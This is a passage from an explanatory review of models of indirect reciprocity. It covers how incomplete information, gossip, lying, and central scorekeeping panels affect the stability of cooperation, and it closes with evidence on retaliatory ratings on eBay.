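So far donor and observer have been ignorant together. Nakamura and Masuda also let each know or not know the recipient independently, which they consider more natural. "Unknown" now becomes a third possible reputation for a recipient, so there are 8 action rules and 64 assessment rules that use the act and the recipient's reputation. They checked all 512 combinations. The only action rule that gave stable and nearly full cooperation was the one assumed above, which helps good agents and strangers and refuses bad ones. (Their criteria partly decide this, because no rule that refuses strangers can produce nearly full cooperation.)

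Observers have a harder choice than donors when they don't know the recipient. Suppose Ana refuses Dan because she knows he is bad, but the observer has never heard of him. Under what Nakamura and Masuda call a suspicious rule, the observer gives Ana a bad label because her refusal looks like defection. If this happens often enough, Ana does better by helping Dan, and agents who help everyone take over the population. Under a trustful rule, the observer gives a donor a good label whatever it does to an unknown recipient. Ana gets a good label, but so does a defector who refuses a good agent the observer doesn't know.

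We can find when each rule holds by making the same comparison as for the leading eight, except that a good label is now worth qb. The last column uses b = 5 and c = 1.

| Who knows the recipient | Assessment rule | Condition | Values of q that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor and observer together | suspicious standing, judging or shunning | qb > c | above 20% |
| Each independently | suspicious standing or shunning | qb > c and q(1 − q)b < c | 20% to 28%, and above 72% |
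| Each independently | suspicious judging | qb > c and q(1 − 2q)b < c | above 20% |
| Each independently | trustful standing, judging or shunning | q²b > c | above 45% |

The gap in the second row means that agents can lose cooperation by learning more. A justified refusal looks bad when the donor knows the recipient and the observer doesn't. This happens with probability q(1 − q), which is greatest when each of them knows half of the recipients. Suspicious judging avoids the gap at these payoffs because an observer who knows Dan will condemn helping him, which makes helping risky too. It has a gap only if the benefit is more than eight times the cost.

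Trustful rules require agents to know more, because a defector loses its good label for refusing to help only if the observer knows the recipient and a later donor knows the defector. But these rules tend to produce higher payoffs when they are stable. Nakamura and Masuda also let donors and observers have different chances of knowing the recipient. Under suspicious rules, giving donors more information can do harm unless observers receive it too, so it makes sense to inform observers at least as well as donors.

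### Punishing instead of refusing

If donors seldom recognise a defector, one response is to make each recognition hurt more. Kim and Murase add a third action, in which the donor pays α to take β away from the recipient. Agents still help good recipients and strangers, but they punish bad ones instead of merely refusing them. A bad label now costs its owner b + β whenever a donor recognises it, and cooperation can be stable if

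$$q\,(b+\beta) > \max(c, \alpha)$$

With α = 0.5, β = 4 and c = 1, the share of recipients that donors must recognise falls from 20% to about 11% when b = 5, and from 50% to about 17% when b = 2. Maintaining the threat of punishment barely reduces payoffs, because there is almost nobody to punish when everyone cooperates.

Donors need a reason to punish, because punishing lowers their own payoff by α and brings them no direct benefit. The assessment rule therefore has to label a donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient without also punishing them. The donor then punishes to protect its own reputation.

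Punishment stops being worthwhile when innocent agents get bad reputations. If observers sometimes assign reputations at random, or if agents often fail to deliver help they meant to give, some decent agents will always have bad reputations, and others will give up some of their own payoff to harm them. Cooperation can remain technically stable while everyone does worse than if nobody helped at all. Kim and Murase find punishment useful when reputations are unknown or when observers mistake refusals for help, because both errors let defectors avoid a bad reputation without giving one to anyone who cooperated. I would not extend this finding to private assessment, where decent agents routinely look bad to somebody. Kim and Murase leave that case to future work.

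### Behaving well only in public

Unseen acts are harmless in Kim and Murase's model partly because donors cannot tell in advance which acts will go unseen. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, donors know whether an interaction is public or private. Observers see every public interaction, which make up a share p of the total, and see each private one with probability w. An *honest* agent helps good recipients and refuses bad ones in both settings. A *hypocrite* does this in public but never helps in private.

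Consider an honest agent about to help a good recipient in private. If it refuses, it saves c. With probability w somebody notices, and it then goes without help, losing b per round, until an observer sees it do a good act. Observers see an overall share p + (1 − p)w of acts, so recovery takes one divided by that share in rounds. Honesty is therefore stable if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{p+(1-p)\,w}{w}$$

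If b = 5, c = 1 and half of all interactions are public, observers must see about 11% of private acts. They must see 18% if 90% of interactions are public, but only 2.4% if 10% are. So more public interaction makes private cheating more tempting, because a cheat who gets caught can soon repair its reputation in public.

The condition for hypocrisy to be stable has p in place of w in the denominator, and honesty and hypocrisy can both be stable at the same payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues examined 256 assessment rules, which could judge public and private acts differently, and found 48 that can stabilise hypocrites but only 9 that can stabilise honest agents. Each of the 9 applies simple standing, stern judging or shunning to public acts, and one of the same three to private acts.

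When the benefit b is less than twice the cost c, in some cases neither strategy is stable. For example, if b = 1.5, c = 1, 30% of interactions are public and observers see 30% of the private ones, then observers see 51% of acts overall, but universal refusal is the only stable outcome. If donors could not tell public from private interactions, the same 51% would be more than enough to keep cooperation stable.

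### Looking more than once

Observers who see a lot can still judge badly if they rely on a single act. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) model private assessment in which each observer samples several of a donor's past acts, judges each one separately, and labels the donor good if enough of them were good. Under their main example, "look twice, forgive once", the observer samples two acts and gives a good label if at least one was good.

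This reverses the drift towards an even split that ruins stern judging when opinions are independent. Suppose again that 90% of observers approve of the typical recipient and that they misjudge 10% of acts. A discriminator and an observer then agree about the recipient 82% of the time. Allowing for misjudgements, the discriminator's act looks good to the observer 76% of the time, so with one look, approval falls to 76%. With two looks and one pardon, an observer disapproves only if both acts looked bad, so approval rises to 1 − 0.24², or about 94%. At the same misjudgement rate, a population of discriminators that starts from an even split moves to 75% approval, then 84%, then 90%.

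Strictness has the opposite effect. If observers demand that both acts look good, approval falls to 57%. Observing more acts makes this worse, because each one is another chance to catch an isolated mistake. If 4% of a decent agent's acts look bad, an observer who requires ten good acts out of ten will reject it a third of the time. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that strict discriminators did worse than single-look ones against unconditional helpers and refusers, whatever the assessment rule and however many acts they saw.

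In simulations with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5 and 2% rates for both misjudgement and failed help, universal refusal was the only stable outcome when agents used stern judging with a single observation. The "look twice, forgive once" strategy was stable, with cooperation above 99.8%, a figure that must leave out failed attempts to help. However, the strategy cannot invade a population of refusers when rare, so it still needs favourable starting conditions.

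Earlier, Schmid and colleagues found that pardoning bad acts at random damages cooperation. Here the pardon depends on a second piece of evidence, a good act, which a habitual refuser is less likely than a decent agent to supply. The right amount of tolerance also varies. Agents evolve to forgive more when errors are common or when helping takes little from the helper relative to what the recipient gains, and less when judgements are accurate or helping takes a lot.

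Agents don't evolve to use all the information available, even when it is free. Given a choice, they usually settle on the smallest number of observations above one. Well-informed observers are better at recognising decent agents, but they also label less informed rivals as good, and those rivals can then occasionally refuse to help without losing their reputations.

The two-look rule also has that weakness. Under image scoring, and ignoring errors, an agent that skips one gift in ten saves 0.1 per turn. Both of its sampled acts are refusals only 1% of the time, so it loses 0.05 in help and gains more than it loses. Michel-Mata and colleagues confirm that agents who help at random with some fixed probability can invade a population that uses only one such rule, although a mixture of stricter and more tolerant discriminators can keep them out.

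### Records that leave out the partner

An observer may know everything an agent has done and still lack the context needed to judge it. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies records that list an agent's past actions but nothing about its partners. It gives the example of online marketplaces, where users typically rate a partner without knowing how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

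Their game is more general than the donation game. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate, with payoffs scaled so that each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. An agent gains an extra g by defecting on a cooperator and loses l by cooperating with a defector. Dividing our payoff table by 4 puts the donation game in this form, with g = l = 0.25.

Let V be the future value of having "cooperated" rather than "defected" added to one's record. V is the same for every partner because the record does not mention the partner. An agent strictly prefers to cooperate with a good partner only if V > g, and to defect against a bad partner only if V < l. Both can hold only if g < l. In the donation game g = l, so no value of V works. This is the most general form of the old problem with image scoring.

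Some real dilemmas have g < l. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less dangerous for each animal when others join in. For such games, they study a strategy that cooperates only if both agents have fewer than K recorded defections. Once an agent has K recorded defections, its record stays bad for life.

K needs careful tuning. If it is too low, recording errors eventually give most long-lived agents bad records. If it is too high, an agent with a clean record can defect safely for years. An agent one defection short of K must also be willing to defect against a bad partner, even though this ruins its own record. When agents live long and errors are rare, these constraints allow cooperation only if

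$$g < \frac{l}{1+l}$$

and the share of agents with good records cannot exceed l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, at most 71% have good records, and since both partners need one, only about half of all encounters are cooperative.

This seems to conflict with the success of look twice, forgive once in the donation game under image scoring, which also uses only the donor's own acts. The results differ because Clark and colleagues require each action to be strictly the best available against every possible deviation, while Michel-Mata and colleagues mainly tested their rule against a short list of rivals that did not include the agent that skips one gift in ten.

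The missing context can be simple. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), the same three economists prove that records that depend on what both partners did in each encounter can support any action that leaves agents better off than the worst their partners could force on them. The records don't also need to trace each partner's past partners.

### Cheap and fatal ignorance

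The models are easier to compare if agents in each one miss half of one kind of information. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for stable cooperation in the donation game when opinions are public and nothing else goes wrong.

| What is missing half the time | Benefit needed |
|---|---|
| A witness, when the donor cannot tell | more than 1 |
| The recipient's reputation, for donor and observer together | more than 2 |
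| A correct reading of a refusal, which passes for help instead | more than 2 |
| The recipient's reputation, for each independently, under a trustful rule | more than 4 |
| A witness, when the donor can tell | no benefit is enough to sustain help in private |

A larger benefit can compensate if agents miss interactions at random, but not if donors know exactly when they are unobserved or if the record never shows whom they were dealing with.

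Missing an act is the least harmful item in the table, but it becomes one of the most harmful once agents judge privately, because those who miss the act keep their old opinion while others change theirs. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) simulated agents on a network who could learn a partner's reputation only from that partner's neighbours, with a benefit of twice the cost. Four of the leading eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, reward bad agents for refusing each other. These four failed when fewer than a quarter of neighbours witnessed an act. Cooperation was nearly complete when more than 40% did, at least when agents could copy successful strategies from anywhere in the population. The other four rules worked with fewer witnesses, though the simulations tested the rules only against invasion by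 agents who refuse everyone.

At the extreme, only about one agent witnesses each act. Kim and Murase cite a proof by Murase and Hilbe that agents' opinions can then become completely independent of one another, and that no assessment rule keeps cooperation evolutionarily stable when everyone uses that rule.

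## Can gossip restore agreement without a central scorekeeper?

Agents who see different acts can still tell one another their opinions. Theorists have long used this to justify assuming public assessment, arguing that fast gossip leads everyone to the same opinion. But few modelled the gossip itself, as *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) points out. Whether gossip can sustain cooperation without a central scorekeeper depends on how much agreement cooperation requires and how much gossip it takes to reach that agreement.

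### Why independent opinions are fatal

Suppose Ana thinks Dan is bad and has to decide whether to help him while Ben watches. Ben will judge her by his own opinion of Dan. If opinions are independent, Ana can't infer Ben's opinion of Dan from her own, so she has no reason to treat Dan differently from an agent she likes. She should help everyone or refuse everyone, whichever benefits her more.

This is the core of the proof in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024). For example, with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% misjudgement, 87.5% of opinions are good under simple standing when a single observer sees each act. Helping then raises Ana's chance of a good label from Ben by 84 percentage points. That increase is worth 4.2 to her and helping costs 1, so she should help everyone, including Dan. Under stern judging, half of all opinions are good. Ana gets a good label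 half the time whether she helps or refuses, so she should refuse everyone. Discriminating is not her best choice under either rule.

The only exception is a rule tuned so that the gain from helping exactly equals what the helper gives up. Every way of behaving then earns the same payoff, so discriminators have no advantage to keep them in the population. Replacing labels with finer scores doesn't help, because Murase and Hilbe prove the result for any number of grades.

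Agents that help at random pose a related problem, as they did for "look twice, forgive once". In this example, an agent that ignores reputations and helps 87.5% of the time is indistinguishable from agents that use simple standing. The proof starts from a population in which everyone uses the same rule, so a mixture of strategies might still sustain cooperation.

### Copying opinions

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, start from independent opinions and add gossip. Each agent first judges every other agent on one act picked at random. A period of gossip follows. In each round, and separately for each target, every agent picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the target. Nobody weighs evidence or counts votes. Opinions of Dan still converge, because by chance some get copied more than others, until eventually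 only one is left. (Geneticists use the same mathematics for a gene variant that takes over a small population by luck.)

The *duration* of gossip, τ, is the number of rounds divided by the number of agents. After gossip of duration τ, the chance that two agents disagree about a target is e^(−τ) times what it was before. Opinions are independent without gossip and approach the full agreement of public assessment as τ grows.

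Kawakatsu and colleagues also model a more centralised kind of gossip. One randomly chosen agent serves as the source for a period, and each of the others adopts the source's opinion of a target with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own. Two agents who both consulted the source must agree, which happens with probability Q². The two kinds of gossip turn out to be equivalent, and we can describe both by the correlation r between two agents' opinions:

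$$r = 1 - e^{-\tau} = Q^2$$

A population of 100 agents that gossips for 100 rounds therefore agrees as much as one whose agents each take about 80% of their opinions from a single source.

### How much gossip is enough

Without gossip, universal refusal is the only stable outcome under stern judging in this model. With enough gossip, a population of discriminators is stable as well. One condition carries over from public assessment. With μ and μₑ again the rates of misjudgement and of failed help, b/c must be greater than

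$$B = \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_e)}$$

The other condition is that gossip must last longer than a critical duration:

$$\tau^* = \log\left[\left(2-\frac{b/c}{b/c-\frac{1}{2(1-\mu)}}\right)\left(\frac{b/c}{b/c-B}\right)\right]$$

When both kinds of error are very rare, the formula reduces to r > c/(2b), so with b = 5 and c = 1 a correlation of just over 0.1 is enough. The table gives values from the full formula with both error rates at 2%.

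| Benefit divided by cost | Critical duration | Rounds among 100 agents | Opinions taken from a single source instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 82 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 34 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 12 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.03 | 3 | 17% |

More errors raise the critical duration. When b is five times c, it is 0.19 with both error rates at 10%, instead of 0.12. The critical duration also grows without limit as b/c falls towards B, so accurate gossip can at best match public assessment.

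The number of rounds grows in proportion to the population, because an opinion takes longer to die out by chance when more agents hold it. A population of 100 needs 12 rounds, and one of 10,000 needs about 1,200. With a single source, the requirement stays at one opinion in three at any population size. Peer-to-peer gossip could plausibly replace a scorekeeper in a village, but I doubt it could among millions of strangers, at least if they talk at random and copy whatever they hear.

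Even with enough gossip, universal refusal stays stable, so discriminators still need favourable starting conditions. In a population of people, artificial agents might supply some of those conditions. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, adapts the gossip model to populations that mix people with artificial agents whose strategies are fixed. When gossip is scarce, observers often cannot tell whether a refusal was punishment or exploitation, so discriminators' reputations are not much better than refusers'. Artificial agents that discriminate widen this gap and promote cooperation among the people. They interact more often than people do, and people judge them mainly by their acts, which gives observers more chances to recognise a refuser. Pires does not report the size of the effect.

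### Stable is not the same as cooperative

The condition r > c/(2b) tells us when discriminators can resist refusers. To find out how much they cooperate, we can reuse the earlier equation for stern judging, g = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a), where g is the share of good opinions, e the error rate and a the chance that donor and observer agree about the recipient. With correlation r, both think the recipient good with probability g² + r(g − g²), and the chance that they agree is

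$$a = 1 - 2(1-r)\,g\,(1-g)$$

Solving with e = 0.01 gives the following levels of cooperation.

| Correlation r | Gossip duration | Opinions taken from a single source instead | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 45% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 71% | 91% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 99% |

These figures are our own calculations, not results from either paper. They show only the level of cooperation and don't depend on b or c. At r = 0.2, cooperation is 62% whether b is twice c or five times c, but discriminators can resist refusers only when b is five times c.

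Cooperation may be stable even when agents often fail to help each other. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators become stable at a correlation of about 0.10, where they help each other only 56% of the time. Reaching 91% takes nearly seven times as much gossip as stability does. More gossip can add little beyond that point, so agents can do well without being close to unanimous.

### Observers who watch the same act

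Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found simple standing stable under private assessment without gossip. In their model, everyone watches the same acts, which can keep opinions correlated. This may explain the apparent contradiction with Murase and Hilbe's proof.

Whether shared observation produces agreement depends on the assessment rule. Murase and Hilbe's formulas imply that, when mistakes are rare, it produces a correlation between observers' opinions of 0.5 under simple standing and 0 under stern judging. Under simple standing, about half of all bad opinions are one observer's mistake about a popular agent, and the rest concern outcasts whom nearly everyone condemns. So if Ana thinks Dan is bad, there is an even chance that the others do too. Under stern judging, observers split evenly over each agent, so Ana's opinion doesn't help predict anyone else's.

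The correlation also explains why simple standing fails when helping is too valuable. When Ana refuses someone she considers bad, she saves c. But with probability 1 − r the others like him, and then she becomes an outcast and loses b. Refusing him is worthwhile only if c > (1 − r)b, so simple standing can resist unconditional helpers only if

$$\frac{b}{c} < \frac{1}{1-r}$$

At r = 0.5 the limit is 2, which matches the range of about 1 to 2 that Murase and Hilbe derive. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the rule stable at three times the cost with 10% misjudgement. The difference may arise because donors sometimes fail to deliver help. These failures create agents whom everyone condemns, and discriminators refuse to help them, avoiding a cost that unconditional helpers bear.

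The same inequality implies that, with b = 5 and c = 1, simple standing needs a correlation of about 0.8 to keep unconditional helpers out, while stern judging needs only 0.1 to keep refusers out. So stern judging, which does worst when agents judge without gossip, needs far less gossip to become stable. The comparison is a little unfair to simple standing, because an influx of unconditional helpers is less serious than an influx of refusers. Murase and Hilbe cite earlier studies in which users of simple standing and unconditional helpers coexist and keep refusers out, although nobody has established whether this mixture survives against a wider range of strategies.

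Murase and Hilbe tried a rule between these two, under which an observer approves of helping a bad agent only some of the time. When everyone watched every act and 2% of judgements were wrong, approving about half the time was enough to produce cooperation of around 90%. Discriminators were also stable over a wider range of benefits than under simple standing.

All these results concern newcomers who behave differently but judge like everyone else. Murase and Hilbe point out that a newcomer with a different assessment rule might invade if that rule brought its opinions closer to the majority's.

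### Agreement on the wrong verdict

Gossip copies opinions whether or not they are right. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' basic model, it leaves the average reputation unchanged and only makes opinions more alike. Suppose 10% of the population wrongly considers Ana bad. If gossip continues until everyone agrees, there is a 10% chance that they all consider her bad. Gossip thus replaces a few private mistakes with a small risk of a unanimous one. This usually helps cooperation, for the same reason that a central scorekeeper's mistakes do little harm.

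Copying also reduces the number of observations behind the opinions. After 12 rounds of gossip among 100 agents, the agents' opinions of Dan all come from only about 14 of the original 100 judgements. Agents can't see which opinions share a source, so if Ben asks three peers about Dan and all three say he is bad, he may think he has three witnesses when they are all repeating Carla.

This matters when agents combine reports. If each witness is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three independent witnesses is wrong less than 3% of the time. If all three are repeating Carla, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and Ben is more confident than he should be. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open how agents should combine reports from several sources.

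Messages can get garbled too. Suppose one retelling in a hundred turns a good opinion into a bad one, or the reverse. Among 100 agents, after 100 rounds, average support for an agent who started with 90% approval falls to about 55%, and support for one who started with 10% rises to about 45%. Even slightly unreliable gossip therefore erases most of the information if it goes on for long. Kawakatsu and colleagues confirm that such noise lengthens the gossip needed for stern judging and raises the minimum benefit, even if agents can gossip for as long as they like.

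### When gossipers lie

A single liar can do as much damage as this garbling. If one agent in 100 always reports the opposite of what he thinks, the others pick him as a source one time in a hundred, so the effect on average opinion is the same as a 1% error in every retelling. His effect is no smaller in a larger population. Among 10,000 agents, the others consult him a hundred times less often, but they need a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same level of agreement.

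Liars who share a bias have different effects. If everyone tends to pass off bad agents as good, Kawakatsu and colleagues find that discriminators need less gossip to be stable, because opinions converge on approval. Under stern judging, a strong bias towards bad reports can also help when gossip is noisy enough, because opinions then converge on disapproval. Under simple standing and shunning, a bias towards bad reports only makes it harder to keep refusers out. I'd be wary of concluding that lying helps, because these biases apply equally to every speaker and target, whereas real liars tend to praise their friends and run down their rivals. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

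In the donation game, Ana gains nothing directly by smearing Ben, because the help he loses doesn't go to her. She does gain if they compete, for instance to be chosen as a partner, or if she lies for a friend who shares his benefits with her. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* analyses such lies in terms of how far one person's success depends on another's. Kawakatsu and colleagues also cite earlier models in which agents who always pass on false information outperform honest gossipers under certain conditions, though dishonest gossip tends to undermine cooperation.

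Experiments with people suggest that gossip often works despite this. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had participants play four rounds of a public goods game, in which each group member decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. In some groups, participants could send notes about other members to those members' future partners. In some, they could spend points to fine others, with each point taking three from the target. The option to gossip raised both contributions and individual earnings. The option to fine significantly reduced earnings and had no overall effect on contributions, although it raised them in the last two rounds.

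The experiment compared groups with and without gossip, not honest gossip with dishonest gossip, so it doesn't show how many lies a group can tolerate. Motives seem to matter, since one paper's main conclusion is its title, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. How gossip can promote cooperation when some of it is dishonest is still an open puzzle, according to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, a review of the field.

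Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining the evolution of gossip* that people behave well towards gossipers to protect their own reputations, so gossipers receive more cooperation and gossiping spreads. In their simulations, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, agents tend to abandon the strategies of always helping, never helping and helping only those who don't gossip. This gives agents a reason to be known as gossipers, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to tell the truth.

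### Checking what others say

The risk of being found out may deter dishonest gossip. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that punishing a free rider through gossip takes little effort but isn't safe, because the target may discover who was talking, and honest critics face this risk as well as liars. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers two other safeguards, cross-checking reports and social bonds between those who exchange them.

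A simple calculation shows why cross-checking is promising. Suppose that in each round every agent asks three random peers about Ana and adopts the majority view. If 90% of a large population thinks well of her, 97% does after one round and more than 99% after two. With cross-checking, agreement takes no more rounds in a larger population, and it doesn't depend on luck. The majority view also survives a good deal of lying. If speakers say the opposite of what they think in a tenth of reports, Ana's support settles at about 94%. With the same amount of lying, her support would drift towards 50% if agents copied a single peer instead.

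Cross-checking works only if the majority starts out right. If 60% of the population has misjudged Ana, a few rounds of cross-checking will make the mistake nearly unanimous, whereas copying one peer at a time would give her a 40% chance of being cleared. Coordinated lies are much more dangerous than random ones. With three reports per agent, a group that always calls Ana bad can destroy a 90% approval rating if it makes up more than about a ninth of the population.

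## When does a central scorekeeper help, and will agents trust it?

A scorekeeper that announces one verdict on every agent produces agreement at once, while gossip takes many rounds. But this works only if agents follow the announcements, even when what they have seen suggests otherwise. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models how to design such a scorekeeper and whether agents would come to follow it.

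### A panel that broadcasts a verdict

Their scorekeeper is a panel of observers. For each agent, every panel member independently picks one of the agent's acts at random and judges it by the population's assessment rule, so members usually judge different acts. The panel then publicly announces that the agent is good if the number of members who approve reaches a threshold. A strict panel requires every member to approve, while a tolerant panel requires only one. Members also use the announced reputations when they judge how a donor treated a recipient, so they can't disagree about the recipient's reputation.

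The public assessment in the classic theory is equivalent to a panel with one member. A tolerant panel of two weighs the same evidence as a single observer who looks twice and forgives once, but everyone shares the panel's result.

Adding a second member makes the biggest difference under image scoring and shunning, which condemn discriminators for refusing bad agents. Suppose members misjudge 2% of acts and agents fail to deliver 2% of the help they intend to give. A member then approves of a discriminator about 96% of the time if the recipient was publicly good, and 2% of the time if the recipient was bad. If a single member considers a share g of discriminators good, and the panel announces a share G as good,

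$$g = 0.96\,G + 0.02\,(1-G)$$

With a one-member panel, G = g, and about a third of discriminators have good labels. With a tolerant panel of two, G = 1 − (1 − g)², and the share rises to 99.8%. With a strict panel of two, G = g², and the share falls below 0.1%.

Under image scoring, the tolerant panel also removes most of Ana's reason for helping Dan, who refuses everyone. With b = 5 and c = 1, refusing him saves her 1, while her expected loss is about 0.4, because the refusal hurts her only if one member picks it and the other disapproves of the act he picked. But the panel, like "look twice, forgive once", is probably vulnerable to agents that skip a few gifts at random. Radzvilavicius and colleagues didn't test such agents, because their populations contained only discriminators, unconditional helpers and refusers.

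Under stern judging, a strict panel works better. Refusers earn good labels when they happen to refuse bad agents, and a strict panel of two gives a refuser a good label only if both members happen to pick such acts. Without errors, discriminators outgrow refusers once they make up about 13% of the population with a strict panel of two, 20% with one observer and 30% with a tolerant panel of two.

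In simulations of 50 agents, Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that each of the four rules could support high cooperation with the right panel. The best panel always had more than one member, though two were usually enough.

### Why follow the broadcast?

Radzvilavicius and colleagues tested whether agents would choose to follow a panel by placing one follower in a population of discriminators who relied on their own judgement. Agents tended to copy others with higher payoffs. The table shows which panels did best and which attracted followers.

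| Assessment rule | Panel that supports most cooperation | Panels whose followers spread when rare | Panels whose followers then resist private judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | strict | strict | strict |
| Simple standing | strict | all but the strictest, especially with many members | strict or tolerant |
| Image scoring | tolerant, at least two members | tolerant, at least two members | tolerant |
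| Shunning | tolerant, at least two members | hardly any | strict or tolerant |

Under stern judging, a strict panel's broadcast spreads at first because its followers help less often. When agents judge privately, about half of all opinions are good, so a discriminator earns 2. A strict panel of two declares only about a quarter of these agents good. A lone follower of that panel helps a quarter of the time but still receives help half the time, so it earns about 2.25. A lone follower of a tolerant panel helps three quarters of the time and earns about 1.75. Followers of the strict panel benefit from agreeing with each other only once they are common.

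Once nearly everyone follows the panel, an agent that goes back to private judgement does worse, because it sometimes refuses to help an agent with a good public reputation, and others then refuse to help it. Following the panel has the same advantage that "pleasing" gave donors who acted on what observers thought, but the broadcast means donors don't have to find out observers' opinions themselves.

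Agents have less reason to follow a panel if they already judge each donor by the donor's own view of the recipient, which Radzvilavicius and colleagues call empathy. Empathy prevents many unjustified condemnations without any central body. Under simple standing, followers are unlikely to spread in a highly empathetic population. Under shunning, by contrast, followers of a tolerant panel spread only if the private judges are empathetic. Radzvilavicius and colleagues are inconsistent about stern judging. They write in one passage that followers spread only in populations with little empathy, but omit that condition in another.

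Refusers and unconditional helpers make it harder for followers to spread, especially when refusers are common, but followers often still have an advantage. The model also starts with a panel already in place, so it doesn't show how agents who judge privately would set one up.

### Weighing a verdict against experience

Agents can give the public verdict some weight without fully believing it. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, simulated 100 agents who combine their own experience of a partner with other agents' opinions. Each agent weights those opinions by its relationship with the speaker, so two agents can get different answers about the same partner. The simulation has no central score, which limits what we can infer from it about a panel.

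Some agents listen only to friends, the agents that have cooperated with them. Others also learn from enemies and treat the enemy of an enemy as a friend. When others' opinions contradicted their own experience and both kinds of agent followed the opinions 80% of the time, cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles. Agents that used enemies' opinions became more common, and the population split into hostile camps, which defectors then invaded. When agents instead followed their own experience 80% of the time, defectors rarely invaded, but cooperation stayed low.

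The best results came when agents helped with 80% probability whenever their sources disagreed, regardless of which source was favourable. Agents who listened only to friends then took over, and cooperation was high and stable. This generosity was safe because friends' opinions had already filtered out most defectors. A central score open to every rater has no such filter, and Cavaliere and colleagues' agents never lied about their opinions. Applying the same generosity to a marketplace rating would therefore be risky.

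### Keeping the scorekeeper honest

Panel members can take bribes in return for good verdicts. To discourage this, Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest paying members from a tax on the population and withholding pay from those caught. If N agents each pay T per round to a panel of n members, and p is the chance of discovery, they calculate that a member resists a bribe B when (1 − p)B < NT/n.

This condition looks too optimistic. If discovery is impossible, a bribed member keeps its pay, yet the formula still has it turning down any bribe smaller than that pay. Suppose a member who is caught loses both the bribe and one round's pay. Honesty then requires

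$$(1-p)\,B < p\,\frac{NT}{n}$$

Suppose 50 agents each pay 1 to a panel of two, so each member earns 25, and a bribe has a 10% chance of being discovered. The original condition rules out bribes below about 28, but the corrected one rules out only those below about 2.8. A good label is worth 5 to a refuser, so both sides could profit from a bribe of 4. Threatening to withhold pay for many future rounds would help, as would monitoring the panel better.

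The threshold also affects how easily labels can be manipulated. A refuser can buy a good label by bribing just one member of a tolerant panel, but must bribe every member of a strict one. However, a single hostile member of a strict panel can give anyone a bad label. A majority rule avoids both extremes.

The panel also needs monitoring. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, argue that ordinary reputation can do this if the scorekeeper's duties are easier to observe than the behaviour it polices. They give the example of villages in rural Japan that hired "detectives" to protect communal forests. Villagers who took too much wood were hard to catch, but a detective who demanded bribes was likely to be noticed and lose a hard-earned reputation.

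Their model has long-lived agents who sometimes decide whether to repay a stranger's trust and sometimes whether to contribute to an institution. Strangers use both kinds of behaviour to decide whom to trust. An agent repays trust only if its patience, the weight it puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's, is at least

$$\frac{\text{cost of repaying}}{\text{chance of being seen} \times \text{chance of a trust decision next round} \times \text{gain from being trusted}}$$

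Patience is always below 1, so nobody repays if this ratio reaches 1. In the main example the denominator is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, so reputation alone can't sustain repayment that costs 0.25 or more. A contribution costs a third as much as repaying and is three times as likely to be seen, so the same ratio for contributing is a ninth as large. Many agents who would otherwise cheat will therefore contribute, and the institution spends what it collects on monitoring and fines.

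If each unit of contributions produces three units of such incentives, some cooperation survives even when the cost of repaying is more than three times the old limit. If each unit produces only a third of a unit, the institution makes little difference. Most agents must also be patient, because impatient ones won't contribute. Where cooperation is already easy, the institution slightly lowers payoffs.

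The argument is persuasive when villagers can watch the detective, but weaker when the detective can be bribed in secret. Lie-Panis and colleagues assume that contributions are easy to see, and they leave cases where individuals subvert the institution for personal gain to future work. A scorekeeper that publishes the evidence behind its verdicts would come closer to meeting their assumption.

### Retaliation on eBay

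Commercial marketplaces have run central rating systems for decades, and their records show problems that are missing from the models. Unlike the panel members, marketplace raters have a stake in their verdicts because they are parties to the transactions they judge.

Until 2007, eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could see the buyer's rating before leaving one. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels analysed about 700,000 transactions from seven countries in *Engineering Trust* (2012). The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but 0.35 when the buyer did. When both left a poor rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

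When both sides left a rating, both ratings were poor in only about 1% of cases, but the threat of a poor rating in return kept other buyers from reporting bad transactions. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions, yet fewer than 2% of buyers' ratings in the American and German samples were negative, neutral or later withdrawn.

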